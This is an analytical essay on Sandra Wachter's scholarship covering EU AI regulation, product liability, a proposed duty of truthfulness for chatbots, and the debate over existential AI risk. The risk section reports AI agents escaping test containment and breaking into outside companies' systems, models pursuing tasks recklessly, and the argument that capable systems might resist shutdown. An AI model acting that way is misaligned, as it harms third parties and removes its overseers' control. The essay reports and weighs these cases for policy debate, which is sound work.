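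The analogy fits the basic duties well but the upper tier less well, since providers in that tier must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. Wachter objects that these providers mostly test their own models in private, so authorities learn of problems only after a serious incident. The Commission could already ask for documents under the 2024 text, and since 2 August 2026 it can back its requests with fines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the Commission sent requests for information about three weeks after that date. Companies still don't have to submit to routine outside testing.

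Setting a limit for bias or falsehood is also harder than setting one for lead. Chemists can measure lead, and doctors know roughly how much is harmful, but there is no agreed unit for bias or falsehood, as Wachter's own work on fairness metrics shows. A legislature could hardly write a limit without such a unit.

### How much lobbying explains

Wachter blames much of this on lobbying, some of which is well documented. In late 2023 Germany, France and Italy tried to remove most of the provisions on general-purpose models and threatened to vote against the whole Act. Wachter cites press reports of lobbying by Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the French and German companies that many hoped would rival OpenAI. The three governments argued that strict rules would stifle these newcomers and leave Europe more dependent on American firms. Days after the final agreement, Mistral announced a partnership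 with Microsoft, which Wachter found disappointing.

It is harder to show what the lobbying changed. Wachter infers from the sequence of events that it weakened the final rules. This is plausible, but governments that want a domestic AI industry might have taken the same position without being lobbied. She is more careful about the high-risk rules, writing that the lack of prior approval for Article 6(3) assessments "might be the result of lobbying efforts" and that this "remains speculative". In the essay's abstract, however, she attributes self-certification and the broad exceptions to lobbying without qualification. The more cautious wording in the body is preferable.

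Lobbying over the threshold has continued since. One submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks for the removal of the duty to track compute used for synthetic data, on the grounds that little of that data may end up in the final training set.

### Who can claim compensation

When Wachter wrote, the EU was working on two liability directives. One revised the old product liability rules to include software and AI. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, had called the pair "half-hearted", and Wachter draws on his criticism.

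The revised Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work. National law may add compensation for pain and suffering that results from one of these. The directive does not cover financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. If the ranking software misreads a woman's foreign degree and she misses out on a job as a result, she can claim nothing under the directive unless the episode makes her ill, whereas she could claim if a defective warehouse robot broke her arm. Other laws, including the GDPR and the rules against discrimination at work, may still help her, but Wachter considers such sectoral protection insufficient for AI.

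Even a person with a covered injury has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Wachter therefore concludes that the directive is not really a strict liability regime, and she recommends a "no-fault" one. That term is confusing because product liability is already no-fault, and her objection is to how hard it is to prove a claim. A court can order the company to disclose documents, but a claimant without expert help may not understand them. The court will presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned, but Wachter thinks that showing any of these will often be as hard as proving the defect.

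She calls the burden "almost insurmountable", which overstates the difficulty under the directive as adopted. Article 10(4) requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Article 9 lets courts order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. The AI Act may also help claimants. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* notes that a model maker that fails to disclose relevant limitations might face a presumption of defect. According to the same analysis, it is uncertain how courts will treat a model that is only one component of someone else's product.

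Few people have used these rules. Wachter cites Commission estimates of 209 to 452 product liability cases a year across the EU, with personal injury compensation ranging from €1,500 to €700,000. The revision removes the old €500 threshold for property damage and an optional cap of €70 million, but she doubts courts will award much more.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for injuries the agent causes, even if the company is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear its AI agent's losses. The new rules close one gap by bringing AI clearly within product liability, but they still exclude financial losses, the exclusion Wachter objected to most.

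The Commission withdrew the draft AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Wachter had found several problems with the draft. Claimants would still have had to prove that an AI system's output caused their loss, the duty to disclose evidence covered only high-risk systems, and a company might have escaped liability by putting a token human in the decision process. The draft did cover some violations of fundamental rights where national law allowed it. Its withdrawal removed no existing protections because it had never become law, but the draft was the only one of the two proposals that might have covered discrimination.

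### Audits, bans and the case for leaving the law alone

Wachter mainly proposes that independent bodies carry out the conformity assessments and audit general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act already requires outside audits of the largest online platforms and gives approved researchers access to their data. The essay is inconsistent about whether mandatory outside assessment needs new legislation. Wachter first writes that the AI Act provides no pathway to it, then recommends that the Commission introduce it under Article 43. That article does let the Commission extend third-party checks to the other listed uses, including hiring, so the recommendation is right about the law.

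She would also ban predictive policing, facial recognition in criminal justice, and most emotion detection, starting with its use in immigration and criminal justice. She would add chatbots, recommender systems, pricing algorithms and most insurance to the high-risk list. On liability, she wants compensation for harms such as discrimination, and powers to order redesigns, recalls and temporary bans, since a company can treat damages as a cost of doing business. The Omnibus adopted none of Wachter's proposed bans. The prohibitions it added in December 2026 cover sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

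Opponents of further rules think the EU has enough already. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right politician who led the European Parliament's work on the Omnibus, told colleagues in October 2026 that the AI Act is a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Wanting to see how one set of rules works before adding another is reasonable, but the argument is weaker because the Omnibus postponed the rules in question.

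Socialist and Green members want a liability law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer responsible. Stanciuc reports that van Sparrentak also wants the law to cover testing and development, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Those break-ins have revived a debate that Wachter began over hiring, credit and policing, and a law written in response to them could easily leave out the applicant with the foreign degree. The 2022 draft might have helped her, but only if no human had reviewed her ranking before the employer turned her down.

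## Careless speech and a legal duty of truthfulness for language models

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) examined chatbot errors that may leave nobody with an identifiable loss, whereas an applicant turned down by faulty software has lost a job. They found that EU law contains no general legal duty to make language models truthful, and proposed creating one for the companies that provide them.

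### What counts as careless speech

One of their examples comes from Herbert Dixon, a retired American judge who wrote about using ChatGPT in 2023. The chatbot attributed a sentence about judges' duties to Rule 2.3 of a model code of judicial conduct. The nearest wording, which is slightly different, is in Rule 2.5. The chatbot also attributed a quotation to an official comment that doesn't contain it. Another judge pointed out the mistakes to Dixon, who wasn't sure whether to call them hallucinations.

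Wachter and colleagues use "careless speech" to mean text that a model generates in response to a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven defects. The text may state something false, rely on a single viewpoint, leave out vital context or give no sign of uncertainty. It may also lack references, cite texts it isn't based on, or summarise a source wrongly.

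Careless speech includes the outright inventions usually meant by "hallucination". In December 2023, for example, Bing's chatbot explained why Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never was. But Wachter and her co-authors worry more about errors that only an expert would notice, and about answers that are true but one-sided. Careless speech differs from lying and disinformation, which both involve an intention to deceive. A model has no intentions, and its provider presumably doesn't want to mislead anyone. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", for speech by people who don't care whether it is true, comes closer, but providers do train their models partly for accuracy.

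The definition is so broad that it covers a correct answer without a reference, which would make it a poor test for liability. The three also accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer is careless.

### Why small errors might add up

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the reference data that developers treat as correct when they measure accuracy. Wachter and colleagues think developers have reduced truth to agreement with this data. A language model learns to predict text, so it tends to repeat the claims that appear most often in its training data. That works for facts that many sources state correctly, but less well for obscure, disputed or recent matters.

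They expect this to make knowledge more uniform. Suppose 70 of 100 books on a war give one account and 30 give another. Readers who browse the shelf will find both, but a chatbot that always gives the more common account will show its users only that one. If people then write 100 new texts from its answers, the minority account falls from 30% of the total to 15%, and the next model trains on all 200 texts. Real models vary their answers and companies filter their training data, so the effect could be much weaker. Safety filters could also strengthen it, because a model that refuses to discuss a genocide leaves it out of its answers about history.

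They offer the Scots-language Wikipedia as a precedent. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of it by looking up single words and fitting them into English sentences, and few people checked. In January 2024 ChatGPT answered a request for Scots with what was essentially accented English. The link is plausible, though they did not trace the chatbot's answer to those pages.

The AI Democracy Projects (2024) tested chatbots on election questions and described a very similar harm, "the steady erosion of the truth" through hundreds of small mistakes.

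### Who already has to tell the truth

A lawyer who copies Dixon's misquoted rule into a court filing is accountable for the error, but the chatbot's provider is not. Wachter and colleagues found the same pattern across EU law, where duties of truthfulness bind only particular professions and institutions.

| Area | Who has a duty | Why it mostly misses model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Advertisers must describe products accurately | A general chatbot is not an advertisement |
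| Journalism | Journalists must give reliable information | A court would have to class providers as journalists |
| Research | Scientists must report honestly | The EU charter that covers company researchers is not enforceable |
| Education | States must ensure objective and pluralistic teaching | Only a product made for teaching comes close |
| Archives and libraries | National laws require accurate records | They apply to the institutions themselves |
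| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines must counter disinformation | It covers services that carry other people's content |

Human rights law provides little basis for a duty of truthfulness. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mostly binds public bodies, and its protection of free expression covers incorrect statements. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no right to be free of false news. It also declines to settle historical disputes, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial.

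The Digital Services Act protects platforms from liability for what users post as long as they stay neutral, and imposes duties in return. A company whose model writes the text is not neutral, so in the three scholars' view it has neither the protection nor the duties. A search engine that builds in a chatbot is still covered, but the Act's idea of disinformation fits deceptive campaigns better than a misquoted rule. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't require truthful output, and the two liability directives covered kinds of damage that careless speech rarely causes.

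The most promising route they found to a legal duty of truthfulness is a German case about Google's autocomplete. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued because typing his name produced the suggestions "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any basis in fact. He lost twice before the Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in 2013. The judges knew the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but held that users expect a real connection between the name and the suggested terms, and that Google was responsible because its own program made the link.

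That reasoning applies well to chatbots, but the remedy is narrower. Google had to act only after a complaint, and then had to prevent similar violations. It had no general duty to check suggestions in advance. The claim also depended on the damage to the claimant's reputation. Nobody's reputation suffers when a chatbot cites Rule 2.3 instead of Rule 2.5, so it is hard to see who would complain.

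### The duty they propose

Wachter and colleagues therefore want new law that requires providers to minimise careless speech. It would apply to companies that offer general-purpose models and those that build specialised products on them, such as medical chatbots. These companies would have to align their models with ground truth, draw on diverse and representative sources, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they do so. According to a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, they would also have to be open about training data and limitations, explain their fine-tuning, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into answers. In Dixon's case, the chatbot might have checked its quotation against the code and warned him that it found no match.

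Providers would consult local stakeholders on contentious topics, and the public would take part in fine-tuning, retraining and setting limits on what a model may discuss. The three scholars cite OpenAI's "Democratic inputs to AI" grants, which funded experiments in public decision-making, as a step in the right direction.

The proposal does not specify an acceptable error rate or an authority to enforce the duty. Its central term, "ground truth", is also unclear. Wachter and her co-authors criticise developers for equating truth with ground truth, yet they make alignment with ground truth the core of the duty. They presumably mean well-supported knowledge in the second case, but a regulator would need an explicit definition.

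### Who decides what is true

Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. Their duty concerns the procedure by which people investigate, justify and debate a claim. This works for the misquoted rule, which anyone can look up, but less well for the causes of a war. A public consultation might favour the majority's account, the same fault they find in models trained on frequency. They ask for answers that include a range of views, but somebody still has to decide which are serious enough to include.

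The conflict with free expression is harder to resolve. A company that might have to pay for wrong answers can protect itself by refusing to answer. Wachter and her co-authors list refusals to discuss persecuted groups among the ways models erase history, so a badly drafted duty could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. They weigh the duty mainly against providers' freedom to do business, which EU law lets legislators restrict in the public interest. They say much less about users' freedom to receive information, which the Charter also protects. The duty would be harder still to defend in the United States, where the Supreme Court has protected even a false claim to a military medal.

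A law that requires a company to show its sources and admit uncertainty interferes far less with speech than one that makes it pay for every false sentence, so the procedural parts of the proposal are the easiest to defend.

### How often chatbots are wrong

Tests from 2025 and 2026 support the claim that errors are common. Gardner (2026) reported on seven AI services before the American midterms in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study from Dewey Digital, which collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The questions came word for word from popular Google autocomplete searches.

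In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline or a required step. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Claude and Copilot accounted for three quarters of the clear errors. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, the services failed to answer 32% of voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

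For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The sourcing figure matters most here because ordinary measures of accuracy miss bad references. However, the graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, and the models are now more than a year old.

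Other tests had better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine would be "ecstatic". The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that chatbots are becoming more accurate. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most testers had rated about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate. Its questions and grading differed too much from Gardner's for the two figures to measure progress.

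### What remains a prediction

These tests count errors at one moment, but Wachter and colleagues predict that errors will build up over years and leave society with poorer and more uniform knowledge. They concede that this harm is hard to measure, and they compare it to environmental damage, which is also gradual and spread across many people. The comparison explains why individual lawsuits won't work, but it doesn't show that the damage is happening.

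*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) provides direct evidence for one step in the process. It describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots on addresses in every American county. Many errors in the more than 3,000 guides came from websites that also appeared to be AI-made. One chatbot's mistake can thus reach another chatbot's users through a web search, even before a new model is trained on it.

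The evidence on training is mixed. Wachter and her co-authors cite research in which image models deteriorated after repeated training on their own output, and expect the same for text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models avoid this deterioration if developers add synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured uniformity in a single experiment on fiction. They found that short stories by people who had received ideas from an AI were more alike than stories by people working alone.

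More people are now exposed to any effect chatbots have on their users. In a Reuters Institute survey, 10% of respondents worldwide said they use chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026).

### Why models guess

Wachter and colleagues blame incentives, arguing that companies build models to be engaging and useful and add safeguards mainly to reduce their own liability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper mostly from OpenAI by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, partly supports this view.

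Kalai and his co-authors trace some errors to statistics. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only above a confidence level $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With $t = 0.75$ an error costs three points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure:

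$$p - 3(1-p) > 0 \iff p > 0.75$$

By OpenAI's own figures, its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of a set of difficult factual questions and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, but it answered almost as many correctly, at 22% compared with 24% for o4-mini.

So incentives matter, although these come more from leaderboards than from liability law. The paper also undercuts the claim by Wachter and her co-authors that models inevitably produce careless speech, since a model can decline to answer. But competition can discourage models from declining. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the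 share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero. A duty to publish error rates and refusal rates together would address this directly, but it would do little about confident answers that give only one side.

Companies have also acted voluntarily. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes links to sources and a partnership with Democracy Works to show reliable voting information. Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships did not prevent significant errors. Links also help only the users who open them, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026). A link to the code of conduct would have helped Dixon only if he had opened it and compared the wording.

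## Present harms, existential risk and what the public is owed

A chatbot that misquotes a rule of judicial conduct does minor, ordinary damage, but in the spring of 2023 much of the debate about AI turned to existential risk. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter warning of a "profound risk" to humanity and asking for a temporary halt to AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, then left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter responded in *No need to wait for the future* that people should "recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of today.

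### The argument of the 2023 comment

The comment makes three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Mittelstadt and Wachter give examples of harm they claim AI already does. A recruitment program might favour men for a computing job because it has learned that most computer experts are men. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers because they looked human but were usually wrong. A medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and nobody can be sure of the industry's total because the data aren't public.

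They also claim that warnings of extinction are speculative. In their view, AI was "not currently on a path" to machines that surpass and supplant human intelligence, if such machines are possible at all. They claim that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverts attention from the real dangers.

Wachter's work on bias and false output supports the claim about present harms, and few people who worry about extinction deny it. But it doesn't follow that anyone should talk less about extinction, since a government can regulate hiring software and also prepare for something worse. The comment's advice therefore depends heavily on the claim that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other.

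Similar advice can be defended without claiming that talk of extinction distracts people. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that present harms should come first because they are more urgent and we can reduce them now, without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. It also asks why anyone would trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work on the AI we have. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes a similar position. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but think "superintelligence" gets disproportionate attention while existing models urgently need governing. These arguments about priorities are stronger than the 2023 comment because they would hold even if talk of extinction distracted hardly anyone.

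### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

By 2026 some critics saw drawing attention away from present harms as a business strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

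The best direct test addresses a narrower question, whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible outcomes. Across the three experiments, the ratings covered how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how large its impact would be.

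The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought immediate harms likelier. The same headlines had these effects on how participants rated the immediate harms, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
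|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |

Only the fall in perceived impact supports displacement, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and didn't reappear in June. The one clear effect was the opposite, as people who read about extinction in the first experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

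This is good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make readers worry less about the other, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose whom to invite. Five headlines in a survey are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, address the institutional version of the distraction argument. They reconstruct it as the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, allowing companies to steer debate towards future risks, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it,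 and whether it would distract anyone.

Most of the argument fails at the second question. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent because they already have money and power, and in other industries, such as tobacco, they have typically played risks down. Kayser-Bril uses the same history to show that AI companies behave differently. On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is out of date, since California now has SB 53. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, money spent on cleaning training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent extinction.

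Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter that Mittelstadt and Wachter criticised. The reasoning should be judged on its merits and is mostly sound, but a few favourable examples can't show how legislators in general spend their time.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while concern about extinction rose. The evidence included Google searches and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. Such data can rule out a collapse of interest, but they can't show how much interest there would have been without the concern about extinction. Suppose articles about present harms rise from 100 to 130 a month while articles about extinction rise from 10 to 100. The share about present harms then falls from 91% to 57%, even though their number has grown. And if the arrival of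 ChatGPT would have led to 150 articles about present harms on its own, talk of extinction has displaced 20 of them. To measure this displacement, researchers would need to compare newsrooms or legislatures that were alike except in how much they heard about extinction.

The EU did postpone some protections against present harms. The Omnibus delayed the rules for hiring and credit software, while the Commission's powers over the most capable models took effect in August 2026. The delay came from missing standards and a drive for competitiveness, and had little to do with fear of extinction.

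### Whether the danger is still science fiction

Swoboda and colleagues describe two main ways AI might cause human extinction. People might use it to make biological or chemical weapons. Researchers have already shown that a system for designing medicines can also generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Alternatively, an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources, so a capable one might resist attempts to switch it off.

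Sceptics of rogue-AI scenarios can still point to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), which reviewed 81 papers for the unstated assumptions behind these scenarios and found many of the claims unsubstantiated. But some evidence now comes from incidents instead of thought experiments. TheWrap reports that in July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of their containment environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers.

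Anthropic described four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

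These break-ins are present harms, and they are also small examples of the loss of control that Mittelstadt and Wachter treated as science fiction. The 2023 comment doesn't account well for incidents that are both. Its remark about the path AI was on is also less convincing now that models can get into a company's systems without anyone intending it. The incidents don't show a system that has a lasting goal of its own, hides that goal from people and can defeat their efforts to stop it. Extinction by the second route would need something like that.

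METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In October, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reassurance based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. The review still doesn't establish how likely extinction is, because a company's inability to rule out misalignment doesn't show that its models will escape control.

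Some specialists have since become more worried. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results. His judgement is informed, but nobody can check it against past cases.

### Acting on a small probability

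People who want action on extinction risk often accept that extinction is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* responds to the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. As the title suggests, the larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability at which it deserves attention, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have.

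Suppose the chance of extinction is one in a thousand and some set of safety measures would cut it by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the measures save on average

$$0.001 \times 0.1 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 800{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

That would justify a great deal of spending, even before anyone counts future generations. If the chance is one in a billion, the same measures would be expected to save less than one life. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and on how much the measures would reduce it, which may be even harder to know. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5% if AI reaches human-level intelligence. The survey only records opinion, but it suggests that one in a billion is a strange number to assume.

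Mittelstadt and Wachter give no probability in their comment, so they don't answer this argument. "Speculative" means that the evidence is poor, which is a reason to be unsure of the probability, not to treat it as zero. The usual response to a new danger is to wait for documented injuries and then regulate. That fails here because, as Swoboda and colleagues put it, humanity likely gets only one chance to respond correctly.

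Someone unsure how large the existential risk is should prefer measures that are worth having anyway, including several of Wachter's proposals. An outside auditor with access to a model can test it for bias and for a tendency to ignore the limits of a task. A duty to report serious incidents covers both discriminatory rankings and break-ins. An article in Time traces present harms and extinction risk to common causes, including that private companies decide which risks are acceptable while the public has almost no say over which models they build.

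Liability serves both concerns less evenly. It works well for the rejected job applicant, if the law recognises her loss. It can help prevent extinction only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents, because no court would be left to hear a claim for extinction itself. Even in a lesser disaster, a company can't pay out more than it owns. And because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover data used only for work, a company whose business data an agent destroyed would have to rely on other laws. The 2026 break-ins and Wachter's older complaints about uncompensated harm thus both support widening the same law.

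The overlap has limits, because checking a credit model for discrimination and checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities require different experts and tests. A regulator with a fixed budget has to divide it between the two.

### The public as shareholder

Wachter's writing in 2026 is more about money. In *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, published in Computer Weekly in July, she wrote that she had always believed AI could be a force for good but, looking back over a decade, was "less sure". She argues that the public already pays for AI because governments give companies tax breaks, direct funding and privileged access to land, water and electricity. She also counts weaker laws on data protection, labour, the environment, liability and discrimination as a subsidy, since they lower companies' costs at other people's expense. She reports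 that demand for electricity and water in Ireland already exceeds supply, and that residents face higher prices.

Wachter concludes that the public is "in all but name a shareholder" of AI companies, but that policymakers promise it little in return. The comparison is loose. Shareholders choose to invest, whereas Wachter complains that governments rarely consult the people who pay. Shareholders also receive part of the profits, so the obvious demand would be public equity or a special tax. She asks instead for wellbeing, because she thinks GDP is a poor measure of social progress, a criticism she shares with the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. She doesn't add up the subsidies or compare them with the taxes that companies pay and the value users get, so she can't show that the bargain is bad overall.

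*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes "post-growth" policies for AI, including a job guarantee, limits on resource use, and a preference for AI tools over autonomous agents. Wachter thinks profitability and human rights are compatible, and she doesn't reject growth.

In October, Mittelstadt and Wachter's *AI's existential crisis* (2026) connected the shareholder argument to the latest warnings. They argue that companies that describe their own product as a possible threat to human existence owe the people who pay for it something better than a promise of growth. In 2023 they had called such warnings a distraction, but they now base this demand on them.

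They have changed how they use the warnings, but this doesn't show that Wachter now believes them. Her July article mentions "severe and uncertain risks for society", but the harms it describes are discrimination, lost legal recourse, damaged health and scarce water. In that article, she neither repeats nor withdraws the 2023 verdict on science fiction. The October argument doesn't depend on whether she believes the warnings. If a company believes its own warnings, it is asking the public to subsidise a danger, and if it doesn't, it is misleading the people who pay.

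### Predicting happiness and answering for it

In a paper that *Royal Society Open Science* accepted in August 2026, Wachter, Mittelstadt, Daria Onitiu and Netta Weinstein argue that EU policy concentrates on making AI less risky, which doesn't make it beneficial. They propose happiness as a further goal. A company would have to predict measurable benefits for public happiness before a government granted or extended its subsidy, and the government would then hold it to the prediction.

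Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking EU AI policy*, explain that they take three sources of happiness from research in psychology:

- Relatedness is the need for lasting bonds with other people and a connection with nature. Chatbots that imitate empathy may take the place of human company, and data centres may take land and water that people use.
- Competence means acting effectively and meeting challenges. Students who hand their work to a chatbot may lose skills.
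- Autonomy means that a person's actions feel like her own. Flattering chatbots that keep people online threaten it, as does new AI-driven advertising.

Psychologists have questionnaires for all three, so the idea is less vague than it sounds. Suppose a company wants cheap electricity to run a tutoring chatbot and predicts that it will improve pupils' competence. The government could give the chatbot to half the schools a year early and compare them with the rest. It would need to test what pupils can do without the chatbot as well as ask how competent they feel, because one can rise while the other falls. A flattering chatbot might raise pupils' scores on a questionnaire about competence or autonomy while doing the damage the proposal is meant to prevent.

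Size is a harder problem. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, an evaluator needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. An effect of 0.1 needs 1,600 people per group, and more if whole schools receive the chatbot together. That is a manageable trial. A general-purpose model that changes average happiness by 0.01 would need 160,000 per group, and by then it would be difficult to find a comparison group that doesn't use chatbots. The proposal therefore suits narrow products much better than the general-purpose models and data centres that receive most of Wachter's criticism. A data centre also serves users far away while its neighbours bear the costs, so somebody has to decide how much a gain for one group counts against a loss for the other.

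Enforcement needs a penalty and independent measurement. A government could hold back part of a grant until an outside evaluator reports, or demand repayment if the promised gains don't appear. Companies would then promise very little, or too much if they had to compete for the money. If they measured their own results, the scheme would repeat the self-checking that Wachter criticises in the AI Act.

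Governments have put social conditions on technology subsidies before. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What the European Commission’s focus on AI industrial policy means*, the United States required companies applying for $150 million or more under its 2022 CHIPS Act to submit plans for providing workers with child care. The European Chips Act included no social or environmental conditions. But while an official can check in an afternoon whether a company has submitted a child-care plan, checking whether it has made people happier takes years, and the company may have spent the money by then.

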